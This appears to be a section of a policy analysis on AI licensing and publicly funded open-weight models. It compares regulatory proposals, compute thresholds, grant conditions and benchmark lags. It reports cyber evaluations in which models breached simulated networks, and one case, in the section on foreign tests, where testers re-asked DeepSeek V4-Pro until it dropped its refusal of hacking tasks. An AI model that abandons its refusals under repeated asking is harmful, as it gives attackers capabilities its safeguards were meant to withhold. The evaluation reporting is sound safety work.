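The claim that licensing is futile is also in tension with another of the critics' objections. Narayanan, Kapoor and Howard all warn that licensing would concentrate the strongest AI in a few companies. If foreign governments give away equally good models, nobody has to depend on those companies, and much of that harm disappears. If the harm is real, the foreign models must be weaker, which means licensing does restrict access to the strongest AI. Both objections could hold if foreign models were strong enough to help attackers but too weak to compete with the big companies' products. That is possible,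 but the critics would have to show it.

Their argument about cost is stronger. A licence that delays a dangerous capability by two years may still not be worthwhile if it drives open developers out of business, and AI Frontiers' point about who bears the burden holds whether or not any foreign government publishes a model. The size of that burden depends on how many developers need a licence. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would apply to university consortia and small companies but achieve very little delay, because comparable models are already public.

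## The view that licensing needs to reach only the strongest models

Most supporters of licensing would require a licence, or a mandatory test before release, only for frontier models, where they expect dangerous capabilities to appear first. Few developers have the chips and money to build such models, so the government would have few developers to monitor, and university consortia could keep publishing without permission. If a foreign project later caught up, defenders would at least have had time to prepare.

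### A few models and a few developers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), closed models have consistently been the most capable.

A new capability can also arrive abruptly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test still shows a large jump between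 models from one developer, but these conditions mean it doesn't show that the models could break into any well-run company.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. Almost any criminal could afford that, but not the cost of training such a model, so supporters of licensing concentrate on the developers.

Licensing also works only if developers depend on something a government can control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* argues that nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly, and was at least somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips could be the equivalent for frontier models. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, notes that the largest training clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of these chips. She thinks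 export controls can realistically limit who builds such clusters, but can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would exempt all the finished public models. Prelude and EuroLLM-22B each used about an eighteenth of that amount, and Apertus-70B used a little under two thirds.

### Three versions of the proposal

Smith, who proposed the three licensing stages described in the first section, would license "frontier AI" but sets no numerical threshold, leaving the definition to policymakers. A federal agency would make the licensing decisions, and he considers the Commerce Department, the Energy Department (which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets) and a new commission for the role. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show through tests that its model behaves safely, and fix any problems the tests found. Smith admits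 that the science of such tests is "very much in its infancy".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his position on open models in July 2026. At the time, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* had just come out. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports that Microsoft coordinated the letter and that 235 companies, including OpenAI, eventually signed it.

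Anthropic published Amodei's answer on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Nor would it address his main fear, that an authoritarian government builds the world's most powerful model, because that government might train the model in secret and never publish it.

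Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and for action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any "sufficiently capable" model, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

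The July post doesn't define "sufficiently capable". The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June comes closer to a definition, covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who also pass the revenue or spending test described earlier. Independent evaluators would examine the models, and a government agency could act if they found a significant risk of catastrophe. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. The framework is slightly weaker than a licence, because once the required evaluation was complete, a developer could release the model unless the agency stepped in.

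Other developers would give the government less power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, the evaluator cannot block a release.

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes tiered release based on each model's risks. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only vetted researchers download it, as UK Biobank does with health data. Others could use it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run the model but can't copy its weights. The developer should not release a model that no tier makes safe, even if most of the world then never gets access to it.

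Government safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Özcan and colleagues want enforceable standards, but they direct their guidance on release decisions mostly to developers and don't name an authority that would issue permits.

| Proposal | What triggers control | Who decides | How it would treat a model like Prelude |
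|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Being "frontier AI", with no number given | A federal agency, before training and before release | Exempt on any ordinary definition of "frontier" |
| Amodei and Anthropic | 10²⁵ FLOP plus high revenue or spending; later perhaps capability | Independent evaluators report, and an agency can block or go to court | Exempt |
| Özcan and colleagues | Risk found when experts test the model against specific threats | Safety institutes develop the standards, developers apply them | Probably open, after a risk assessment |

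The proposals also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Smith and Özcan and colleagues would have the developer show that a model is safe. Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency could act only on specific failings, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of serious risk, and one option would require it to persuade a court first. That protects developers from political favouritism, but a dangerous model could be released before the court rules, and an open model can't be recalled after release.

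### The argument from delay

Supporters can argue for licensing even if it only delays the spread of a capability. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to everyone. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. Toner opposes holding capabilities back indefinitely, but she supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer and better forecasting to make it start earlier. Testing models before release could do both, since it can delay publication and warn defenders about what is coming.

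*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling which models exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also work on reducing the harm a given capability does. Its co-authors include Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper on licensing.

The value of the delay depends on the threat. In AISI's July comparison, the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. That is much shorter than the two years in the previous section's example, but software companies with access to the stronger model could still use it to fix flaws in that time. Governments can act quickly too. When AISI published the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

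Defenders already appeared stretched in late 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that reportedly strained the people who respond to them. Lambert reads this as a sign that the system is working. He may be right, but a strained workforce will get less out of each extra month. Anthropic's framework would fund agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many disclosures as they do now, each within a week.

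A delay of a few months would achieve little against biological weapons. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to build even in the best case. According to the framework, stockpiles, disease surveillance and sturdier infrastructure also take years to build. The argument from delay is therefore reasonably strong for hacking but weak for biology, unless the licence provides far more time than AISI measured or preparation starts well before the dangerous model exists.

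### A threshold that stays put

Better training methods make a fixed compute threshold outdated. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

The same thing could happen to public AI projects. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, and a regulator lowers the threshold to match, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model trained with compute C would need a licence after

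t = ln(10²⁵ ÷ C) ÷ ln(3) years

That is about five months for a model with Apertus-70B's compute and a little over two and a half years for one with Prelude's. By then, a licensing requirement that at first applied to a few rich companies would also cover a university consortium.

If the regulator instead raises the threshold as the frontier advances, the public projects remain exempt from licensing, but so does anyone else whose models reach the dangerous capabilities that frontier models had a year earlier. That is acceptable only if defenders have used that year to prepare. The promise to leave public research alone therefore depends on the argument that delay gives defenders time. Where delay is worth little, as in biology, a regulator would have to choose between keeping that promise and protecting the public from dangerous models.

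Anthropic's framework proposes reviewing the criteria every year and perhaps moving to a capability threshold later. The framework's revenue and spending tests would still exempt most public projects even if the compute threshold were lowered.

### Tests that a foreign consortium need not run

A threshold based on capability would avoid much of this, but someone has to test the model before its release, and no American law could make a consortium in Prague do that. A government could test the model afterwards, as AISI does with Chinese models. This would warn defenders, but it would be too late to withhold the weights.

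Amodei concedes that testing "would need to be global" to be effective, which means that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them. In his June essay he proposed starting with a coalition of democracies that coordinate their rules. That seems more promising for the projects in this debate, since most of their funders are democracies and the EU already requires safety tests above 10²⁵ FLOP. But under such a coalition, a national licence covering the strongest models works fully only while no foreign developer outside the coalition can match them.

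The same test could also lead to different licensing decisions for two equally capable models, and the open one would usually be held back. A company can keep a dangerous closed model behind filters, but an open model's users can remove its safeguards. They may not even need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

Amodei replies that tests should determine whether an open model adds risk, and he cites research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer. Özcan and colleagues describe other techniques, such as defensive layers that resist tampering and "unlearning" dangerous knowledge, but call them early-stage. Until one of these methods works reliably, a rule that formally treats open and closed models alike will restrict open ones more.

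This helps closed developers such as Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Amodei opposed a ban that would have shielded Anthropic from Chinese competitors, which counts against the charge, though mandatory tests might shield it too. His commercial interest is a reason to check the proposal's details closely, but it doesn't show whether the tests would work.

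### When a public project aims at the frontier

Licensing can spare public projects only if their models are weak. EUROPA's funders want a model at the forefront of global capabilities, and if they get one, it will be the kind of model that licensing is meant to cover.

Supporters can answer that they never meant to exempt models just for being publicly funded. A public model that can break into a hardened network is as dangerous as a private one, and its developer should face the same test. This is consistent, but it gives up the claim that licensing and public open models needn't conflict, since they would conflict once the public projects met their stated aims.

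Anthropic's July post calls for testing "all sufficiently capable models", but its June framework would exempt any developer below certain revenue and spending limits, however capable its models were. Domyn is very probably below those limits. A legislature that wanted to follow the July principle would have to drop the financial tests or add a separate rule for capable models from poorer developers.

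### What would refute the view

The view would be wrong if a publicly funded open model matched a capability that had led a government to hold back a licensed model. No general licensing regime exists yet, so the nearest test case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company itself kept from general release in the spring of 2026. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours.

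Open models were still well short of that in July. The best one AISI tested, GLM-5.2, kept pace until step 11 with a leading closed model from February, then stalled. In June, Figueiredo (2026) reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, expected open models to catch up with Mythos within months. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a newer Chinese open model also remained well behind frontier American models.

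Companies developed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If a successor to either model completed The Last Ones while American developers still had to withhold models of that strength, the licence would have failed to contain the capability, but not because of public funding. If EUROPA did so under the same restrictions, it would prove the critics right about public funding.

The argument from delay also depends on when a public model catches up. It would be compatible with catching up after three years, but not after three weeks. Supporters rarely say how long a delay they expect. Unless they say in advance how long the delay should last and what defenders should finish in that time, they can claim that almost any delay was useful.

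## The view that public funding gives governments control over release

On this view, a government can control a publicly funded project more easily than a private one. The Commerce Department relied on a disputed reading of export law to take Anthropic's models off the market, whereas a government that pays for a model can write its demands into a contract. If it also owns the supercomputer, it can refuse to start the training run or stop it halfway. EUROPA, for example, will train on machines owned by public bodies, which could insist on safety tests, protection against theft or a delay before anyone publishes the weights.

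Only the funder gets this control, so an American licensing authority gains nothing from the EU's contracts unless the EU wants the same conditions. European funders have so far used their contracts mainly to require openness.

### Conditions before training starts

A funder can set conditions as early as the call for proposals, covering both who may apply and what they must promise. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), the competition that EUROPA won required more than open weights and architecture. A private company had to lead each bid, applicants needed experience with models of over 100 billion parameters, and the model had to comply fully with the AI Act. DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* also lists a commitment to give a broad community access to the model.

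The two summaries and the European Commission's own call page mention no safety test before release and no rule for protecting the weights from theft. The detailed rules are in a separate guide for applicants, which may include such requirements.

The promise to comply with the AI Act adds little, since the Act would apply anyway. The Commission could have gone further by contractually requiring the winner to meet the Act's systemic-risk duties even if EUROPA stays below 10²⁵ FLOP.

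An earlier EU competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, gave its winners a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, they then had to either release the model under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A winner with a dangerous model could therefore have published its findings and kept the weights private. The summaries of the 2026 competition, which asks for a model more than ten times as large, mention no such alternative.

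Grant agreements can contain a similar exception. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU research money, lists a Horizon Europe topic on general-purpose AI under which open access to results is expected "unless there is a legitimate reason or constraint". A funder could accept danger to the public as a legitimate reason, though it isn't named in the wording.

The EU pays more than half of OpenEuroLLM's budget, so a threat to stop paying would be serious. But whatever the grant requires on safety, it did not stop the consortium from publishing Prelude without safety filtering. Prelude is so weak that this was probably a reasonable choice, and it reveals little about what the EU would do with a dangerous model.

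A funder also loses influence over a project as the project spends its grant. SPRIND, Germany's federal innovation agency, runs an AI competition that limits this problem by paying in three stages. A team can receive up to €3 million, then €8 million, then €15.5 million, and a jury decides after each stage which teams advance. A team entering the last stage has received at most €11 million of a possible €26.5 million, so it still stands to lose more than half of the possible funding. SPRIND's jury assesses technical and commercial progress, but another funder could use the same schedule and require a safety test at each stage.

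### Time on the machine

A project with a grant still needs computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is open to participants in EU-funded research projects such as OpenEuroLLM. Reviewers judge proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation, none of which is about danger. In a similar call from EuroHPC JU (2024), two independent experts scored each of these criteria from 0 to 5, and a proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total.

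Allocations under the 2025 call last six months. A project that trains for longer must apply again, and EuroHPC could ask for safety results before granting more time. It currently asks for much less. According to EuroHPC JU, users of its AI computing centres generally commit to acknowledging the machine in their publications, helping with publicity events and submitting a report when the allocation ends. Under the 2024 call, the report was due within three months after the project finished, by which time a developer might already have published the model.

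The organisations that run the machines can act faster. LUMI's general terms of use (LUMI, 2026) allow it to reject an applicant, and to suspend an account without notice if it has good reason to suspect a breach. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) requires users of a EuroHPC machine in Sofia to get written approval before they depart materially from the project they proposed. They must also manage the risks of any work covered by the AI Act and document that work.

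These rules would let an operator stop a project that secretly trained something other than what it had described, but they would be much less useful against one that did what it had promised and produced something dangerous. LUMI's general terms do not require testing a model before publishing it.

If anything, the rules encourage publication. LUMI requires users to make their research results public unless they have agreed otherwise, for example in a commercial contract. Non-commercial users of Discoverer must publish within a set time. A paper might be enough, since LUMI's terms call for release "preferably for peer review" and don't mention weights. A developer who wants to keep weights private would still be wise to get permission in advance.

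Military use is the only kind of misuse that several of these rules specifically prohibit. The 2024 call required applicants to promise not to use their results for military purposes, and HPC Vega's *General Terms of Use* restricts the Slovenian machine to civil applications. Discoverer's policy bans military use of both the machine and a project's results. But these promises bind only the project, and outsiders can download the published weights without promising EuroHPC anything.

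Discoverer's security rules are more practical. Each user must have an individual account and keep the login keys private, and only a project's members can open its folder. This makes it harder to steal an unreleased model. But the rules are the same for every project on the machine, and a funder that expected foreign intelligence services to want the weights would need much stronger ones.

### Who owns the weights

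Ownership would be the strongest contractual control, because an owner can decline to publish. European public bodies generally don't ask for it. LUMI's terms transfer no intellectual property to the operator unless the parties agree otherwise. If the operator closes an account, the user has 90 days to ask for a copy of the files, and the operator promises to make a reasonable effort to provide one. So an operator could halt a training run and then hand over the unfinished weights to a team that could continue elsewhere.

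A funder could avoid this without owning the model by requiring its written consent for publication, including publication of any version the team finishes on other machines. Including those versions would matter for EUROPA because the prize covers only part of the computing time it may need.

### Testing first and releasing in steps

To have real control over release, a funder would have to combine several of these powers. Before training, it would publish a list of dangerous capabilities and the test results that would count as failing. The developer would keep unfinished versions private, unlike OpenEuroLLM, which uploaded them during training. Outside evaluators would test the model partway through training and again at the end, with and without its safeguards. The developer would receive the last payment only after following the resulting decision on release.

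The developer could release the model in stages, first running it on its own servers, then letting vetted researchers download it, and finally publishing the weights. It can withdraw access during the first stage, but its control is less secure once researchers can download the model, as the LLaMA leak showed.

### What the supporters want

The proposal closest to this design comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes tiered release standards, much like those of Özcan and colleagues, that would let vetted researchers use models too risky for general release. CFG also complains that European funders spend heavily on computing and training but comparatively little on preparing society for misuse.

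CFG also suggests giving applicants with open-source plans preferential access to public computing. This is hard to reconcile with its release standards, because a team has to promise openness when it applies, before there is evidence that its model is safe. CFG could resolve this by giving preference to teams that promise to publish their model if it passes safety tests.

Mitchell Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project behind the Firefox browser, argues for AI as public infrastructure. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Baker (2026) proposes funding only projects that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires detailed information about the training data but not the data itself. She would give more money and computing time to projects that publish more, and reserve a fixed share of public computing for them. She would also make good governance a condition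 of funding and check it throughout the project.

Baker and CFG would treat a dangerous model differently. If a public project built a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks, CFG would probably limit it to vetted researchers. Under Baker's rules, a project that did so would no longer meet the minimum for funding, because open-source AI must be available to everyone. Her conditions give the public a claim on the model, which she wants to remain in force even if someone buys the company that built it, but they don't give the government a veto.

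In her experience, secrecy mostly lets companies hide their mistakes, while Firefox became more secure because outsiders could find and report its flaws. When Anthropic's Mythos raised fears about AI-assisted hacking, Britain's National Health Service made its source code private by default. Days later, the UK Government Digital Service published guidance that public code should normally stay open.

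But that guidance is about software that the new models might attack, not about publishing the models. Firefox's developers could fix a flaw and send users the fix, but nobody can correct the copies of an open model that attackers already hold. Baker's examples support publishing training data and methods better than publishing the weights of a model with dangerous skills.

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" would give governments more control than grant conditions. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund and run together. If governments ran an AI laboratory in the same way, they would employ the researchers and own the models, so they could decide whether to release them without relying on a contract with a company.

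Whether member governments held anything back would depend on the laboratory's charter. CERN's 1953 convention excludes work for military requirements and provides that results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". EuroHPC's users accept much the same two conditions today. An AI laboratory that closely copied the convention would have committed itself to openness before building anything. If its charter instead required every member's consent to publish weights, each government would have a veto. A country with a licensing regime could then gain real influence over a foreign model by joining, but a member that wanted to keep the best models from its rivals could gain the same influence.

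### Promising release too early

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge illustrates the main weakness of this view. The EU asked for a model that would outperform the best existing systems, and required open weights before anyone knew what the model would be able to do. If EUROPA proves dangerous, the EU will already have required a release that nobody can reverse.

The requirement to comply with the AI Act might allow an exception to the open-release requirement. If EUROPA posed a systemic risk that its developers couldn't reduce enough for open release, the two requirements would conflict, and the Commission could argue that the law comes first. The published summaries don't cover this case. It would be simpler to require open weights only if the model passes specified tests.

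Such a condition has a cost, because tests will sometimes block a harmless model. Let p be the chance that the finished model is dangerous, H the harm from publishing a dangerous model and B the benefit of publishing a safe one. The test catches a share d of dangerous models and wrongly blocks a share f of safe ones. Compared with an unconditional promise to publish, the test is worth

p × d × H − (1 − p) × f × B

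before the cost of running it. Suppose there is a 2% chance of danger, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models but blocks 10% of safe ones. The test is then worthwhile if publishing a dangerous model would do more than about six times as much harm as publishing a safe one would do good. That is a low bar for a model that could help with large cyberattacks. For Prelude, the chance of serious danger was so small that an elaborate test would probably have wasted money. The formula also overstates the cost of a false alarm, since the developer can publish a wrongly blocked model later.

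A better objection from supporters of unconditional openness is that the developer might want to fail the test. Domyn sells AI to businesses, so if a failed test released it from its promise to publish, it could keep a model trained with public computing time and sell access to that model. The developer should therefore not run the deciding test, and a failed test should also restrict what the developer can sell.

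### The promoter as judge

A funder may also be a poor judge of the danger. The Commission enforces the AI Act, but it also launched the competition, announced EUROPA as the winner and, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*, presented the project as proof that Europe can develop advanced AI with its own talent. If EUROPA failed a safety test shortly before its launch, the Commission would have to decide whether to stop the release of an open frontier model it had promised Europe. EuroHPC is no more neutral, since EuroHPC JU (2026) describes its purpose as making Europe a world leader in supercomputing.

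A promoter has some reason to be careful. CFG warns that one serious misuse incident could discredit open models in general, and misuse of a model with the EU's name on it would embarrass the Commission more than misuse of another developer's model. But a promoter gets credit for a launch immediately, while harm may come much later or be hard to trace to a particular model.

An independent evaluator would help, and EuroHPC already separates some roles in another programme. According to EuroHPC JU, member states have no role in evaluating consortia's bids to build AI gigafactories, its planned very large computing centres. A panel of independent experts and a financial institution support the evaluation. The aim is a fair tender rather than safety, and EuroHPC's governing board still chooses the consortia. Advice of this kind would be too weak for a dangerous model, because a board that wanted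 to launch the model could overrule it.

The evaluator's finding would therefore have to bind the funder as well as the developer. The best time to agree to that is when the call opens, before any official is attached to a particular model. If the call set the thresholds, the Commission could not relax them for EUROPA without giving the losing applicants reason to complain.

Baker would be wary of giving a funder this much power. She argues that people who don't build a technology rarely make good decisions about it, and she wants a body that protects funded projects from political interference. A government could use its power to block dangerous models to suppress a model that answers questions about its ministers frankly. Published thresholds and an evaluator outside the funding ministry would reduce that risk, because officials could stop a release only by pointing to a failed test.

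## How close publicly funded models come to the frontier

Safety conditions in a grant matter only if public money can produce a dangerous model. The critics' argument that licensing is futile depends on public projects getting near the frontier, while the case for a narrow licence depends on them staying some way behind it. The published evidence favours supporters of a narrow licence for now, but it is patchy because the developers ran most of the tests themselves and seldom included closed models.

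### The developers' own tests

The widest comparison is in the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (February 2026). EuroLLM's developers tested their model and a dozen open models from other teams on the same questions, and three large open models judged whether each answer matched the correct one. None of the models tested could reason at length before answering, which probably held back some of the companies' models, such as Qwen 3.

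The table gives some of the results, scored out of 100. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MATH-500 covers school and early university mathematics. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs. The last two columns show average scores across the EU's official languages for general knowledge (MMMLU) and translation (WMT24++).

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MMMLU, EU languages | WMT24++, EU languages |
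|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B (public, multinational) | 50.8 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 83.9 |
| Apertus-70B (public, Swiss) | 41.9 | 21.4 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 61.7 | 76.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (US non-profit, fully open) | 66.5 | 36.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 45.8 | 26.8 | 49.4 | 59.3 | 54.3 | 75.1 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B (Mistral) | 67.4 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
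| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 66.6 | 47.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B (Alibaba) | 76.7 | 58.6 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 80.6 | 82.2 |

GPQA questions have four answer choices, so random guessing would score about 25. EuroLLM-22B barely beat that, and Apertus-70B fell below it. The exception is translation, where EuroLLM-22B did as well as Gemma and slightly better than Qwen. When the University of Edinburgh announced the model, it claimed "competitive - or superior" performance on multilingual tasks against models of similar size. That is fair for translation, but on general knowledge in the same languages, EuroLLM-22B was 10 points behind Gemma and 15 behind Qwen.

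Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in July 2024, beat Apertus-70B on eight of the ten English tests in the full comparison, although Apertus came out more than a year later and has almost nine times as many parameters. EuroLLM-22B did a little better than Llama 3.1 8B in English and much better in other European languages.

Apertus's developers report broadly similar results in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). Their 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.6 on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, while Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size, scored 87.5. On a standard set of programming problems, Apertus scored 47.0 and Llama 3.3 scored 75.6. Apertus did better on tests of language and culture. Before any instruction training, it scored highest of all the models they tested on XCOPA, a test of common-sense reasoning in several languages.

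Scores depend somewhat on who runs the test. When Apertus's developers ran IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, Apertus-70B scored 75.2 and a preview version of EuroLLM-22B scored 72.8. When EuroLLM's developers ran it, the same two models scored 61.2 and 61.6. Each team found its own model slightly ahead, so a gap of a few points between public models means little. Gaps of 20 or 30 points between public models and the best company models are harder to attribute to differences in testing.

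Less evidence is available about Prelude 9B's performance. The model card that OpenEuroLLM posted during training lists no scores and says evaluation is ongoing. The card describes a smoke test, a quick check that nothing is badly broken, in which each unfinished version completed four simple sentences, such as one about the capital of France, in each of 36 languages. The consortium published evaluation results with the finished model, but the Lupa.cz and IlSoftware.it news reports on the release don't quote any. Prelude is unlikely to be much stronger than EuroLLM-22B, since it used about as much compute and has had no instruction training.

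None of these tests measures dangerous skills directly. But the Apertus team manually tested its finished models with requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other risks, and found nothing that would have justified delaying the release.

### What outsiders found

The best evidence from outside the projects comes from companies that use Apertus. Ibrahim (2026) interviewed two of them for *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Artificialy, a firm in Ticino, often prefers Apertus for translation, especially between Switzerland's national languages. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, has not used it for a client but tested it in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5, from July 2026, followed instructions better and more readily indicated when it lacked information, but it still made claims that its sources didn't support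 more often than Liip would like.

Artificialy also found version 1.5 weaker than other open-weight models at agentic work, where a model carries out a task in several steps on its own. This matters more for licensing than a low score in mathematics, because breaking into a network requires chaining many steps together. CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct*, a page on a price-comparison site, lists a score that rounds to zero on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of multi-step work at a computer's command line.

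Comparisons with closed models are scarce. LLMBase's *Apertus 70B Instruct vs. GPT-5.5 (xhigh)* scores Apertus at 13.5 and GPT-5.5 at 66.0 on a blend of reasoning tests. GPT-5.5 came out seven months after Apertus, and LLMBase appears to compile other people's results, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### Four months or two years

A widely cited estimate puts the best open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published it in May 2026. It covers the period since January and uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

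But companies, most of them Chinese, built the open models that set this pace. One of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

The estimate also varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, about seven months on a test of furniture assembly instructions in September 2026, and six to seven months on hacking skills in October 2026. The hacking figure is within the range that AISI found in July. *How far behind are open models*, from the makers of a private test called WeirdML, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight.

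These lags measure how long open models took to match earlier closed models, not how long they will take to match today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the time from when a closed model first scored at least as well as an open model to the open model's release. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026 because it matched GPT-5.4. It scored 51 on the index used, while the strongest closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody yet knew how long open models would take to reach 60.

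A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

The only direct estimate of the lag for public projects is much longer. Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at Artificialy, told Ibrahim that the first Apertus was already about two years behind the best American models when it launched. This is one practitioner's judgement, but the Llama comparison supports it. If Apertus was weaker in English than a small model from 14 months earlier, it was more than 14 months behind the best models of the time.

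If public projects stayed two years behind the frontier, they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, in about spring 2028. If Chinese companies stayed as much as eight months behind and kept publishing their weights, they would have released a similar model well over a year earlier. So the argument from delay currently depends on what those companies do.

### What JUPITER could train

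JUPITER has roughly 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. In theory, each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers normally use for training. Real training runs are slower because the chips spend time waiting for data from each other.

Apertus provides a good check, because its developers used the same type of chip. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little more than the simple formula gives. That is about 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. With 4,096 chips running, each chip processed 723 tokens a second:

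723 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

This is about a third of the theoretical maximum, so 35% is a reasonable if slightly generous assumption for JUPITER, and more cautious than the 40% assumed earlier for EUROPA. The whole machine could then do

24,000 × 0.35 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP per day

Runs also lose time to failures and restarts. At 723 tokens a second per chip, training Apertus would have taken about 59 days, but its developers think 90 days is realistic with overheads. That lowers average throughput to about 21% of the chips' maximum. The last column of the table uses this rate.

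| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Whole of JUPITER, at 35% | Whole of JUPITER, with overheads like Apertus's |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 5.4 × 10²³ | 18 hours | 30 hours |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 13 days |
| Apertus-70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 9 days | 15 days |
| EUROPA, if it uses all 400 billion parameters per token | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 50 days | 82 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 91 days | 150 days |
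| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |

The company figures come from Epoch AI, which labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. If they are roughly right, Europe already owns a machine that could in three to five months match the compute used to train GPT-5, but matching Grok 4's would take too long to be useful.

No project gets the whole machine, however. EuroLLM's next grant is two million chip-hours on JUPITER, which at 35% comes to

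(2 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (3.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

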